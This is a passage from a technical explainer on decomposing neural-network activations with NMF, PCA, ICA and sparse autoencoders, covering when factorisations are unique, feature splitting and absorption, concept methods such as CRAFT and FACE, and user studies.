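2. NMF with six atoms replaces it with a U of 196 by 6 and a W of 528 by 6. Together they have 1,176 + 3,168 = 4,344 numbers, about 4% of the original.
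3. Each column of U has one coefficient per position. Arranged as a 14 by 14 grid and laid over the photograph, it is a heatmap of where the group is active.
4. Each column of W is a direction in activation space, so feature visualisation can produce an image for it.

A reader gets six small images and six coloured heatmaps, which may overlap because a position can use several atoms.

The notebook also estimates how much each group contributes to a class by multiplying the group's share of the activations by the gradient and adding up the results. The gradient measures how much the class score would change if each activation rose slightly. Since this is a linear approximation, the contributions of the six groups add up to that of the reconstructed layer. The program sorts the groups from left to right by the position where each is strongest. The two furthest to the left contribute +3.75 and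 +3.76 to "Labrador retriever", and −0.51 and −0.31 to "tiger cat". The two furthest to the right contribute −0.53 and −2.12 to "Labrador retriever", and +1.18 and +0.77 to "tiger cat".

Olah and his colleagues report that, in their experience, NMF groups seemed more independent and meaningful than groups found without the non-negativity constraint, although the NMF groups describe the activations less efficiently. They did not measure this.

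### What to factorise, and how to connect two layers

Gradients and attributions can be factorised as well as activations. Factorising the activations gives groups that describe what the network detected. Factorising the gradients would give groups that describe what would change its output, and factorising the attributions (activation times gradient, as in the class contributions above) would give groups that describe what caused the current output. One could also look for groups that work reasonably well for all three. Gradients and attributions can be negative, so plain NMF cannot factorise them directly. *Understanding RL Vision*, a later article in the same journal, combined attribution with NMF to study a network that plays the video game CoinRun, and obtained features that detect objects in the game.

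*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also proposes a way to make the groups of two layers compatible, so that groups in an earlier layer combine into groups in a later one. If the later layer already has six groups, the program calculates the attribution of each activation in the earlier layer to each of the six. It then replaces every channel with six copies and divides the activation among them in proportion to the absolute values of those attributions. With only two later groups, an activation of 3 with attributions of 2 and −1 would become 2 and 1. With six, the table grows from 528 columns to 3,168. After factorising this table, adding up the six copies of each channel turns every atom back into 528 numbers.

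The factorisation therefore treats two positions with identical activations differently if they feed different groups later on. The article mentions one drawback, which is that a channel whose attributions vary across the image tends to end up in separate groups. Ignoring the signs also treats evidence for a later group like evidence against it. Olah and his co-authors were not confident in the method and expected something better to replace it. In *Multi-aspect Matrix Factorization based Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Saini and Papalexakis instead form groups that each include images, pixels and neurons from each hidden layer.

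### One image or a whole dataset

Each neuron group fits only one photograph, so neuron groups cannot supply the shared parts that an atlas needs. They are what *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) calls a local explanation, which applies to one or a few inputs, rather than a global one. A "red" direction from one photograph and a "circle" direction from another are of little use if neither means anything outside its own photograph.

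The limitation comes mainly from the data. A single photograph contains few combinations of features, so some features always appear together, like the tree and the sidewalk in the previous section. A milder case arises in the example with fur and eyes if we remove the position that shows only an eye. The remaining vectors are (1, 1, 0, 0), which is "fur", and (1, 1, 1, 1), which is "fur" plus "eye". NMF can rebuild them equally well with the atoms "fur" and "eye" or with "fur" and "furry eye". A photograph that shows an eye without fur would rule out the second pair.

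The obvious remedy is to stack the rows from many images and factorise them together. The code barely changes, because the helper that reshapes activations for NMF accepts arrays with any number of dimensions, according to the documentation of the related library Lucent. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2024) builds its matrix this way, with one row for every position in every image. All rows share the same W, so an atom has to be useful in many images. Fel and colleagues chose a middle option and factorised one class at a time. Their atoms apply to all photographs of rabbits, for example, but the procedure does not connect an atom for white fur in rabbits with one for white fur in dogs.

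Even with shared atoms, coefficients must be computed for each new image. Mikriukov and colleagues use the dot product of the new activation vector with each atom. This gives the exact coefficients in PCA, but overestimates them when non-negative atoms overlap. For the vector (3, 1) in the cat example, the dot products are 3 and 4, while the true coefficients are 2 and 1. Keeping W fixed and applying only the update rule for U is more accurate. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out that the coefficients in NMF and k-means, unlike those in PCA, are not a linear function of the activations, and suggests that this nonlinearity may be essential for finding good concepts.

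Factorising a large dataset also takes a lot of memory, because U, unlike W, grows with the number of images. For the atlas's million activation vectors and 512 neurons, a factorisation with 100 atoms has 51,200 numbers in W and 100 million in U. *DUNE* (2026), which used semi-NMF for comparison, had to limit it to a sample of 400,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), because the program keeps every token's coefficients in the graphics processor's memory. An SAE doesn't store U. It learns from small batches and uses its encoder to recalculate the coefficients when needed, including for new inputs. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) gives these two properties as the reasons SAEs have attracted so much attention.

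## Why can the same activations be split in more than one way?

In the example with fur and eyes, the atoms were ambiguous because no position showed an eye without fur. Atoms can be ambiguous even when the data contain every combination. Four neurons and four coloured shapes are enough to show this.

### Two exact answers for four objects

Suppose a layer uses the compositional code from Thorpe's examples, with only two colours and two shapes. Its neurons stand for red, blue, circle and square, in that order, and the activation matrix has one row per object.

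| Object | Activation vector | With attribute atoms | With object atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (1, 0, 1, 0) | "red" + "circle" | "red circle" |
| Red square | (1, 0, 0, 1) | "red" + "square" | "red square" |
| Blue circle | (0, 1, 1, 0) | "blue" + "circle" | "blue circle" |
| Blue square | (0, 1, 0, 1) | "blue" + "square" | "blue square" |

Each attribute atom is a single neuron, so "red" is (1, 0, 0, 0). The object atoms are the four rows of the matrix, which makes each a conjunction atom. Both sets have four atoms, contain no negative numbers and rebuild the matrix exactly.

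NMF has no third exact answer with four atoms, apart from changes to their order and scale. Atoms cannot subtract, so the ones that rebuild a red circle can only contain "red" and "circle". Each object therefore needs either separate atoms for both of its attributes or an atom of its own. Sets that mix the two kinds of atom are always larger. For example, replacing "red" with "red circle" and "red square" gives five atoms.

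Both factorisations have zero error, so we can't use the error to choose between them. If we choose the sparser one, we get the object atoms, because each row then uses one atom instead of two. The usual penalty on the sum of the coefficients leads to the same choice. If all atoms have length 1, the sum for a red circle is 2 with attribute atoms and √2 (about 1.41) with object atoms. A method that rewards sparsity would therefore not show that a red circle is composed of "red" and "circle", even though this layer has a neuron for every attribute.

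### How the number of atoms changes the answer

Adding "green" and "triangle" gives nine objects and six attributes. With six atoms, the attributes give the only exact factorisation, by the same reasoning as before. Once there are nine atoms, each atom can again represent one of the nine objects.

The change begins before that, at eight atoms. The sparsest exact answer then replaces "red" with "red circle", "red square" and "red triangle", while the blue and green objects are still sums of attributes. Rebuilding all nine objects once takes 15 uses of an atom, compared with 18 with only attribute atoms and 9 with only object atoms. Describing c colours and s shapes takes c + s attribute atoms or c × s object atoms. Two colours and two shapes need four atoms either way, which explains the tie in the smaller example.

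*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) uses the same nine objects to explain how SAEs may go wrong. A small SAE might learn the six attributes, and a larger one might learn the nine combinations because they are sparser. Adding atoms can therefore make a dictionary less useful for understanding how a layer composes its activations.

Adding an atom in PCA leaves the earlier ones unchanged. Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek (2023), in *Decomposing Activations into Features*, point out that NMF does not guarantee this, so finding the right features may depend on guessing their number correctly. Choosing the smallest number of atoms that gives zero error would work for the nine objects, but on real activations the error shrinks gradually as atoms are added, with no obvious place to stop. Researchers who factorised the activations of AlphaZero, a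 chess program, settled on 36 atoms after trying a range of numbers.

### Missing combinations and varying strengths

If red squares never occur, the two-by-two case has only three rows, and three object atoms rebuild them exactly. The attributes still need four, so anyone looking for the smallest exact factorisation would now choose the objects.

The difference shows up when a red square first appears. The attribute atoms can reconstruct its activation vector exactly. The vector also equals "red circle" minus "blue circle" plus "blue square", but NMF does not allow subtraction. The closest NMF can get with these three atoms is half of "red circle" plus half of "blue square", which gives (½, ½, ½, ½) and leaves half of the squared length unexplained.

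Attributes can fit the activations better than objects when strengths vary. So far, every active neuron has had an activation of 1. Suppose instead that a pale red circle produces (½, 0, 1, 0). No multiple of the "red circle" atom matches this vector, but "red" and "circle" rebuild it with coefficients of ½ and 1. If the strengths of colour and shape vary independently for all four objects, the attributes give the only exact factorisation with four atoms. This is why the theorem by Peng and colleagues requires sufficiently varied amounts as well as all the combinations. An SAE may still learn the objects when the variation is small, because its training objective trades some error for using fewer atoms.

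### PCA and ICA on the same shapes

PCA first subtracts the average of the four rows, (½, ½, ½, ½), which leaves the objects at the corners of a square in a plane. One axis of this plane runs from blue to red, along (1, −1, 0, 0), and another runs from square to circle, along (0, 0, 1, −1). PCA finds the plane, but it chooses its axes by variance, and the variance is the same along every line in the plane through the centre. The diagonal from blue square to red circle, (1, −1, 1, −1), therefore meets PCA's criterion as well as the colour axis does, and the axes a program returns depend on arbitrary details of the computation.

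If the variances were unequal, PCA would pick out one set of axes, though not always a useful one. If colours produced larger activations than shapes, it would return the colour axis first. If red squares were missing, it would first return the diagonal from blue square to red circle.

ICA can correctly pick the colour and shape axes over the diagonals if all four objects are equally common. An object's colour then gives no information about its shape, so these two axes are independent. The diagonals are dependent, because an object at either end of one is always in the middle of the other. ICA requires the sources to be independent and at most one of them to be normally distributed. Independent normal values with equal variance form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, so ICA cannot identify the original axes.

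With three colours, the coordinates cannot be independent, because red, blue and green exclude one another and no pair of axes through three separate points gives independent coordinates. Donoho and Stodden make this objection about pictures of a figure with moving limbs in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*. An arm can be in only one position at a time, so its positions cannot be independent.

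### When is a factorisation unique?

If A = UWᵀ, then UQ and Q⁻¹Wᵀ also multiply to give A for any invertible matrix Q. Mathematicians often call this rotation freedom, although Q can also stretch and skew the atoms. *An Exterior Method for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) notes that such a Q connects any two exact factorisations if the number of atoms equals the rank of A (its number of linearly independent rows). Requiring non-negative entries excludes many choices of Q. A factorisation counts as unique if the remaining choices only reorder or rescale the atoms.

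Donoho and Stodden describe the problem geometrically. With non-negative coefficients, every row of A lies inside a cone whose edges are the atoms. Any wider cone also contains the data, so constraining only the coefficients, as semi-NMF does, always leaves infinitely many answers. NMF also keeps the cone inside the region where no neuron has a negative activation. If every entry of A is positive, there is still room to widen or narrow the cone a little, so a unique answer requires zeros in the data.

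*Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Rajkó, 2022) gives a stricter necessary condition for a unique factorisation. The rows that use one atom must not all be among the rows that use another, and the same goes for the neurons that two atoms involve. Hierarchical features break this rule, because "weekday" is present whenever "Monday" is. Lowering the coefficient of "weekday" on Mondays and adding the same amount of the "weekday" direction to the "Monday" atom leaves the total unchanged. This can continue until the coefficient of "weekday" on Mondays is zero.

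A factorisation is guaranteed to be unique if each atom has a neuron that no other atom uses and also appears alone in at least one row. These conditions are called separability. According to *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025), the idea comes from hyperspectral imaging, which records many wavelengths of light. There, it means that each material fills at least one pixel by itself. In the coloured shapes example, "red" has its own neuron but never appears without a shape, while "red circle" has a row to itself but shares both of its neurons with other objects. Each factorisation therefore meets only one of the two conditions. A compositional code will usually fail the condition about rows, since objects rarely have a colour and no shape.

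Donoho and Stodden tried to replace that half with a more realistic requirement, that the data contain all combinations. They state that NMF must then recover the true parts. They tested this on 256 images of a stick figure with four limbs, each in one of four positions. NMF found all 16 limb positions, though traces of the torso, which was in every image, appeared in several atoms. But their theorem can't be correct as stated, because the two-by-two shapes meet its conditions and can be factorised in two ways. The proof needs three linearly independent rows that don't contain red, but there are only two. The proof has the same gap for three colours and three shapes, although its conclusion is true there.

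The sufficiently scattered condition is a weaker alternative to separability. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) explains that the rows of coefficients only need to spread widely enough, and none has to use only one atom. The coloured shapes fail this condition too, because the colour coefficients in every row add up to the same total as the shape coefficients, which confines the rows to a thin slice of the space. Gillis and Rajkó point out that the condition is hard to check for other data.

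A factorisation can also be partly unique. In the reduced version of the fur example, every exact NMF with two atoms contains "fur", but the other atom can vary between "eye" and "furry eye", so a researcher could trust only the "fur" atom.

### Finding the answer is also hard

Even when a unique answer exists, a program may not find it. Vavasis (2007), in *On the complexity of nonnegative matrix factorization*, proved that exact NMF is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2011), in *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, found a polynomial-time algorithm for any fixed number of atoms, but gave evidence that the time must grow steeply as that number increases. With two atoms, an exact factorisation is easy to find if one exists. *Strong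 NP-Hardness of Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) argues that the problem is hard even with two atoms when the data are noisy.

These worst-case results explain why practical programs rely on local improvements, although separable data are much easier to factorise. *A universality theorem for nonnegative matrix factorizations* (2016) proves that the set of exact factorisations of a single table can be arbitrarily complicated, so running such a program from many starting points may not reveal all of them.

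### Conditions that real layers probably break

Activations after a ReLU contain many zeros, which helps NMF, but most activations in language models have few zeros. Real data also lack many combinations of features, and they include hierarchies and features that always occur with others.

Most uniqueness results don't apply to a layer in superposition. Gillis and Rajkó note that these results mostly concern cases where the number of atoms equals the rank. The rank cannot exceed the number of neurons, but superposition needs more atoms than neurons.

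Sparse dictionary learning has uniqueness results for this situation, but they require the atoms to overlap little. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that when atoms overlap more, several sparse combinations of them can produce the same activation vector. With the object atoms, for example, "red circle" plus "blue square" gives (1, 1, 1, 1), and so does "red square" plus "blue circle". Barez and colleagues think large overlaps are probably unavoidable in large language models.

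### Different runs, different atoms

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) measures how much dictionaries differ when only the random seed, which sets the starting values, changes. Atoms from two runs were matched one to one to maximise the average cosine between pairs. This average is the score, and a score of 1 means that the dictionaries are identical. The figures below are for dictionaries of 2,000 atoms trained on activations from DINOv2, an image network, with 90% of the coefficients at zero.

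| Method | Agreement between runs | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| SAE with a sparsity penalty | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4% |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 89.3% |

The TopK SAE rebuilds the activations far better than semi-NMF, but its atoms are much less reproducible across runs. Fel and colleagues interpret a reproducibility score of about 0.5 as meaning that half of the atoms reappear in another run and half are new. But the average would be the same if every atom were about 57 degrees from its match, so the score doesn't show how many atoms a researcher could rely on. In one comparison, the second most important atom for "rabbit" had no good match in another run; the closest had a cosine of 0.58.

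Barez and colleagues report that SAEs trained with different random seeds often share fewer than half of their features. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to reappear across seeds, while rare ones vary more. Groups of related features are more stable than individual features.

High agreement does not prove that the atoms are right. Semi-NMF scores 0.925 even though it has infinitely many exact answers in principle, presumably because the algorithm and its starting point lead to similar ones. In the coloured shapes example, a method that always returned the four objects would score 1 for agreement, whether or not the objects were the right atoms.

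### Splitting and absorption

As SAEs grow, narrow atoms replace broad ones, which researchers call "feature splitting". Leask and colleagues cite an example in which an atom for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, split into atoms for letters, digits and encoded text. Splitting can be useful. Barez and colleagues describe how an atom for "bank" might split into atoms for investment banks and river banks, although it might also split into atoms that merely detect the word.

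Larger SAEs split old atoms, but they also add features that smaller SAEs miss. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes by inserting atoms from a larger one into a smaller one, which they call stitching. If the error falls, the atom adds information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the atom repeats information already there. They tested eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 atoms on the language model GPT-2 Small, and two on the newer Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,536 atoms in one GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close match in the SAE with 768. One of these was an atom for "make sure". When it was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.589 higher than usual, compared with 0.293 for the larger SAE. So keeping the dictionary small to avoid conjunction atoms leaves out some features entirely.

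Absorption is harder to notice. Barez and colleagues give the example of an atom for words that start with S. It may not activate on "short" because an atom for that word already includes part of its direction. This is the same exchange as in the "weekday" and "Monday" example, and sparsity favours it because one active atom replaces two. The reconstruction is no worse, but someone who relied on the "starts with S" atom would miss some of those words. One can detect such cases by fitting a linear probe for the same property and looking for inputs where the probe detects the property, the atom is inactive, and another active atom points in the probe's direction.

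### Atoms made of other atoms

Leask and colleagues found that some atoms in larger SAEs resembled several atoms in a smaller one, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". To test whether such atoms are combinations, they trained a second SAE, or meta-SAE, on the 49,152 atoms of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 atoms and used about four of them to rebuild each original atom.

Many of the decompositions are interpretable. The atom for Albert Einstein breaks down into science, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The atom for rugby includes sports activities, references to Ireland and words starting with R. The meta-SAE's atoms also resemble those of a small SAE trained directly on the network, and replacing them with the small SAE's closest matches made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

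The researchers also tested whether an atom can be identified from descriptions of its parts. They gave these descriptions to a language model, GPT-4o-mini, and asked it to choose the matching atom from five descriptions. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 atoms, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. However, the four wrong options were random atoms, so a rough match in topic was often enough to find the right one.

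The meta-SAE explains 55.47% of the variation among the original atoms, so the Einstein atom is only partly the sum of its readable parts. The remainder might be noise, or it might be information specific to Einstein, which would justify a separate atom. The parts are not necessarily final either, because they depend on the number of atoms chosen for the meta-SAE and on its reward for sparsity. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size of SAE gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they are unsure whether such a list exists. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

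### Repairs and their costs

Archetypal SAEs are designed to be reproducible. Fel and colleagues require each atom to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, much like the atoms of convex NMF. Using all the activations would take too much computation, so they first reduce them to 32,000 cluster centres with k-means. In the relaxed version, each atom may also differ slightly from its average. In the table, this version agrees between runs about as well as semi-NMF and explains almost as much variation as the TopK SAE.

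The relaxed archetypal SAE also did better at recovering known objects. The team made twelve sets of collages, with four objects in each collage drawn from a collection of 9 to 20, and reduced each collage to a single activation vector. For each object, they then checked whether some atom's coefficient indicated its presence. With DINOv2, the accuracy was 0.945 for the relaxed archetypal SAE, 0.830 for semi-NMF and 0.814 for the TopK SAE. Always answering "absent" would be right in 56% to 80% of cases, depending on the collection. Each SAE had as many atoms as there were objects in the collection, but nobody knows that number for a real layer.

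Besides the clustering step, the drawback is that the atoms are more alike. Their coherence, usually defined as the largest cosine between any two atoms, was 0.973, compared with 0.728 for the TopK SAE. When atoms are this similar, more than one sparse combination of them may rebuild the same activation vector.

The constraint does not ensure that the atoms are attributes rather than conjunctions. In the original coloured shapes, every average of real rows contains both colour and shape, so the strict version can rebuild the data exactly only if the four objects are among its atoms. Subtracting the average activation first, as Fel and colleagues do, allows the atoms to be attributes. The average of the two red rows is then (½, −½, 0, 0), a pure colour direction. But the atoms can also still be the four objects, which still give the sparser factorisation.

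Nested dictionaries, also known as Matryoshka SAEs, address splitting and absorption more directly. They arrange the atoms in groups of increasing size, each containing the previous one, and train every group to rebuild the activations by itself. With nine coloured shapes, a first group of six atoms would have to learn the attributes to rebuild everything, and adding object atoms to a larger group would not reduce the error further. The resulting code is less sparse, with two active atoms per object instead of one, and training requires several reconstructions for each input. Researchers also have to choose the group sizes, since a first group of nine could again learn one atom per object.

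Another option is to change the network. Barez and colleagues describe work that further trains a language model together with its SAE, while keeping the SAE's atoms at right angles to each other. Each activation vector then has only one description in terms of the atoms. However, the atoms describe the retrained network, and the original may have represented the same things differently.

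## What has factorisation found in image networks, and do people understand it?

A small error does not prove that a factorisation has found the right atoms, so studies of image networks have also examined whether the atoms match things people recognise, and whether seeing them helps people predict what the network will do. Most of these studies call the atoms "concepts".

### Several photographs at once

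The neuron groups of 2018 were each fitted to a single photograph. In *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018) stacked the activation vectors from several photographs and applied NMF to them together. Each atom then has one heatmap per photograph, and these heatmaps mark the regions that the network represents similarly.

They first factorised activations from the last convolutional layer of VGG-19, another network trained on ImageNet, using small sets of photographs, some with only five images. In a set showing a gymnast, when NMF had one atom, it covered most of her body. With two atoms, NMF separated her midsection from her limbs, and with three it also separated her arms from her legs. A fourth atom covered the beam. Since adding an atom to an NMF can change all the others, this orderly splitting is some evidence that the layer itself groups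 body parts this way. The method also found parts of pyramids and of the Taj Mahal, neither of which is an ImageNet class.

To measure how well atoms match parts, Collins and colleagues compared the heatmaps with outlines that people had drawn. The score is the area shared by the heatmap and the outline, divided by the total area they cover together. With three atoms, the scores on photographs of cows were 41% for the head, 59% for the neck and torso, and 22% for the legs. A model trained on labelled parts scored 42%, 61% and 31%. The gap was larger for horses, where factorisation scored 29% on the head and the trained model scored 47%. The researchers had named the atoms after looking at only five of about 140 photographs, so names chosen from a few examples fitted the rest reasonably well.

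Such scores depend on the labels. In photographs of motorbikes, two of the three atoms matched the label "wheel", although their heatmaps showed that one marked the top of the wheels and the other the bottom. Results also varied between classes. In a test where a single atom had to locate the main object, it succeeded for 79% of cats and 4% of chairs.

Heads, legs and wheels usually belong to different activation vectors, as the parts of the fireboat scene do, so finding them does not show how any one vector is composed.

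### From atoms back to predictions

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues used NMF in a method called invertible concept-based explanations (ICE). Mutahar and Miller (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, explain that ICE describes activations in terms of atoms and can turn that description back into activations. It also approximates the classifier by giving each atom a weight for each class. A reader sees example images for each atom and how much the atom counts towards a class such as "wolf".

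PCA would lose less information on the way there and back, but Collins and colleagues consider its atoms harder to interpret. Mutahar and Miller credit ICE's non-negative atoms with better interpretability and fidelity than earlier kinds of concept vector. (Fidelity here is how often the approximation agrees with the network.)

In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) object that ICE finds concepts tied to a location, so that it treats grass at the bottom of an image as a different concept from grass at the top. But the order of the rows does not affect NMF, so such a split would have to come from the activation vectors themselves.

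### How CRAFT works

CRAFT stands for "concept recursive activation factorization". It explains one class at a time.

1. Fel and colleagues collect images that the network assigns to the class. They go by its predictions instead of the true labels, which keeps its mistakes in the sample.
2. They cut random crops from these images and enlarge them to the size that the network expects. An earlier method, ACE, cut out irregular segments and filled the surroundings with a fixed value, which could itself influence the activations. Crops are less of a problem because modern networks often see them during training.
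3. They run each crop through the network up to a chosen layer and average the activations over all positions. Each crop therefore contributes a single row to the activation matrix.
4. They apply NMF with 25 atoms. To show what an atom stands for, they display the crops with the highest coefficients, sometimes next to a feature visualisation.
5. They estimate how much each atom matters to the class, using a measure called the total Sobol index. They multiply every coefficient by its own random number between 0 and 1, rebuild the activations, and let the rest of the network calculate the class score. An atom matters if the score still varies a lot when the other atoms' random numbers stay fixed.
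6. For a new image, they keep the atoms and look for the non-negative coefficients that fit best. They then calculate how each coefficient would respond to small changes in the pixels, which gives a heatmap for each atom. No simple formula links the coefficients to the pixels, so they derive these responses from the conditions that the best fit must satisfy.
7. If an atom is still hard to understand, they take the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for it and factorise their activations in an earlier layer. They expect later layers to merge the features of a class, so the parts may still be separate further back.

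In symbols, if Y is the class score and Mᵢ is the random multiplier for atom i, the total Sobol index is

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y)

Suppose only two atoms affect the score. Each has an index of 1/2 if Y = M₁ + M₂, and 4/7 if Y = M₁ × M₂, where neither atom affects the score without the other. In the second case, the indices add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction. The index therefore includes joint effects, but with many atoms it doesn't show which ones work together.

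To test the index, Fel and colleagues removed atoms in order of importance. The class score fell faster with the index's ranking than with an older one based on gradients. The same was true when the atoms came from PCA or ICA, so the advantage does not depend on NMF.

For "chain saw", the researchers recognised the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. ResNet50 misclassified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel", and the two most influential atoms seemed to stand for dirt and ski pants. People who clear snow with a shovel often wear ski pants, which look similar to the astronaut's trousers. When the team gave the network random weights, the atoms mostly grouped crops by colour, which suggests that the readable atoms reflect what the network learned.

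Because step 3 averages over positions, a crop with an engine on the left and a blade on the right will use the atoms for both, even if no position in the layer represents both. Swapping the engine and the blade would leave the crop's row unchanged, provided the activations only moved with them. Many of CRAFT's sums may therefore show what is in a crop without showing how the layer combines several features at one position, which is the question the atlas left open.

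### Keeping the network's prediction

NMF minimises the error in the activations without accounting for what later layers do with them. If a later layer multiplies one neuron's activation by 100, an error of 0.05 in that neuron changes the result by 5. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using photographs of trains, all of which ResNet-34 had classified correctly. When the network received CRAFT's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its accuracy fell to 40%.

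FACE adds a second term to the NMF objective:

½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL(h(A) ‖ h(UWᵀ))

Here h stands for the rest of the network, up to the class probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities after reconstruction are from the original ones, and is zero if they are identical. The constant λ sets the weight of this divergence. The usual multiplicative update rules no longer work, so the program uses gradient descent and sets negative entries to zero after each step.

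The table gives average results for ResNet-34 on ten ImageNet classes. The deletion score is higher when the network's accuracy drops sooner as the most important atoms are removed.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Change in predictions (KL) | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.484 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.752 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.891 |

ICE rebuilds the activations best but changes the predictions most. FACE changed the predictions least on all three datasets tested, although its lead over CRAFT is small in this case. Bhusal and colleagues also prove a bound on how much the probabilities can change. For an average divergence of 0.220, the total change in the probabilities is at most 0.66 on average, out of a maximum of 2, so the guarantee is fairly weak here.

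The methods can give different answers about what the network relies on. For rabbits, CRAFT ranks the head first and FACE ranks the fur first. Bhusal and colleagues consider fur the more faithful answer because FACE scores better on two similar tests, one that deletes atoms and one that adds them back. But these tests give no advantage to atoms that combine. An atom for a whole rabbit would score very well on both, since removing it would destroy the prediction and adding it back would restore it.

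The new term has a similar limitation. It depends on U and W only through their product, so it has the same value for any two factorisations that rebuild the same activations. For the coloured shapes, "red" plus "circle" and the single atom "red circle" both leave the prediction unchanged.

FACE extends CRAFT but still treats each class separately, and Bhusal and colleagues say that adapting it to transformers is not straightforward. Work on newer image networks such as DINOv2 often uses SAEs instead, including the archetypal SAEs from the previous section. Bhusal and colleagues did not test FACE's atoms on people, and they note that the new term could affect how easy the atoms are to understand.

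### Chess positions instead of photographs

Atoms in image classifiers may look more understandable than atoms elsewhere because things in photographs, such as a dog's ear, are easy to recognise. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) applied NMF to a network trained on chess rather than photographs. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without any human games. Its network is convolutional, like InceptionV1, but its grid is the chessboard. Each layer has 8 by 8 positions, one per square, and 256 channels with no negative activations.

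The team fed 10,000 chess positions through the network, which gave an activation matrix with 640,000 rows and 256 columns for each of its 20 blocks. They factorised each matrix separately into 36 atoms, for 720 in total. To interpret an atom, they laid its coefficients over the board for 50 randomly chosen positions and looked for a pattern.

Someone who knows chess can interpret some of the atoms. Two atoms in the first block mark squares that a piece can reach by moving diagonally up to three squares towards the upper right, one for the player's pieces and one for the opponent's. Each convolution combines neighbouring squares, so the network needs several blocks to compute longer moves. An atom in the third block counts the opponent's pieces that can move to a square, and its coefficient rises with the number of pieces. Another atom appears to mark good moves for the player, such as capturing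 an undefended queen.

Most atoms in later blocks remain unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest that they may have chosen the wrong number of atoms, that activations in later blocks may no longer refer to the square they belong to, or that some atoms may be too complex to understand without tracing them back to earlier blocks. Their successful interpretations are also provisional. The patterns held in most of the 50 chess positions, but they say an interpretation is only definitive after a quantitative test, ideally one that changes the input.

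The result makes it less likely that readable atoms are a by-product of training on photographs with human labels. But the team selected the examples and didn't report what share of the 720 atoms they could read.

### Do the atoms help people?

Researchers who name atoms usually know what they hope to find, so Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT on people recruited online, using a procedure from an earlier study. In each of three training sessions, participants saw five images with the network's prediction and an explanation, then predicted the network's answers for seven new images without explanations. The score, called utility, is their average accuracy divided by that of people who trained without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

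There were three tasks, each with a different classifier. In the first, a biased network distinguished huskies from wolves. In the second, a network classified leaves by features that non-experts struggle to see, and in the third, a network often confused red foxes with kit foxes. Each participant saw only one kind of explanation. The groups for CRAFT, CRAFT without heatmaps and ACE had between 22 and 32 members per task. (For the husky task, the paper gives a total of 84 people, but the groups add up to 76.)

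| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without heatmaps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Best method that only shows important pixels | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

CRAFT helped a great deal with huskies and wolves, where participants predicted 95.5% of the network's answers in the last session, compared with 62.9% without explanations. With leaves, it was barely better than a heatmap of important pixels. With foxes, people who saw CRAFT's explanations did worse than those who saw none, and their accuracy in the last session was 49.4%, about chance. None of the other methods beat the no-explanation baseline on this task either. The paper lists participants only for the three concept-based conditions. The other scores presumably come from the earlier study, so small differences between the rows are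 hard to interpret.

The scores for ACE also allow a rough comparison between NMF and clustering, because ACE groups image segments by clustering their activations. People did better with CRAFT's atoms than with ACE's groups in all three tasks, even without heatmaps. However, the two methods also differ in how they cut up the images and rank the results, so NMF may not be the reason. Fel and colleagues used PCA atoms only in computational tests, not with participants, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much reconstruction accuracy one must give up for atoms that people understand better.

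People can often, but not always, see what the crops for one atom have in common. In a separate study, 73 volunteers looked for the intruder among five crops, four from one atom and one from another atom of the same class. Machine-learning experts found it in 70% of cases and other participants in 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. After CRAFT had split the atoms in an earlier layer, the figures rose to 75% and 67%, but only the non-experts' increase was statistically significant.

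Participants also saw a crop next to two groups it belonged to, one for the original atom and one for the narrower atom. About three quarters of the time, they said the narrower group fitted better. This is not surprising, because a smaller group selected for similarity will usually look more uniform. For the same reason, participants could prefer the group for a conjunction atom such as "red circle" to the group for "red".

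### Using several atoms together

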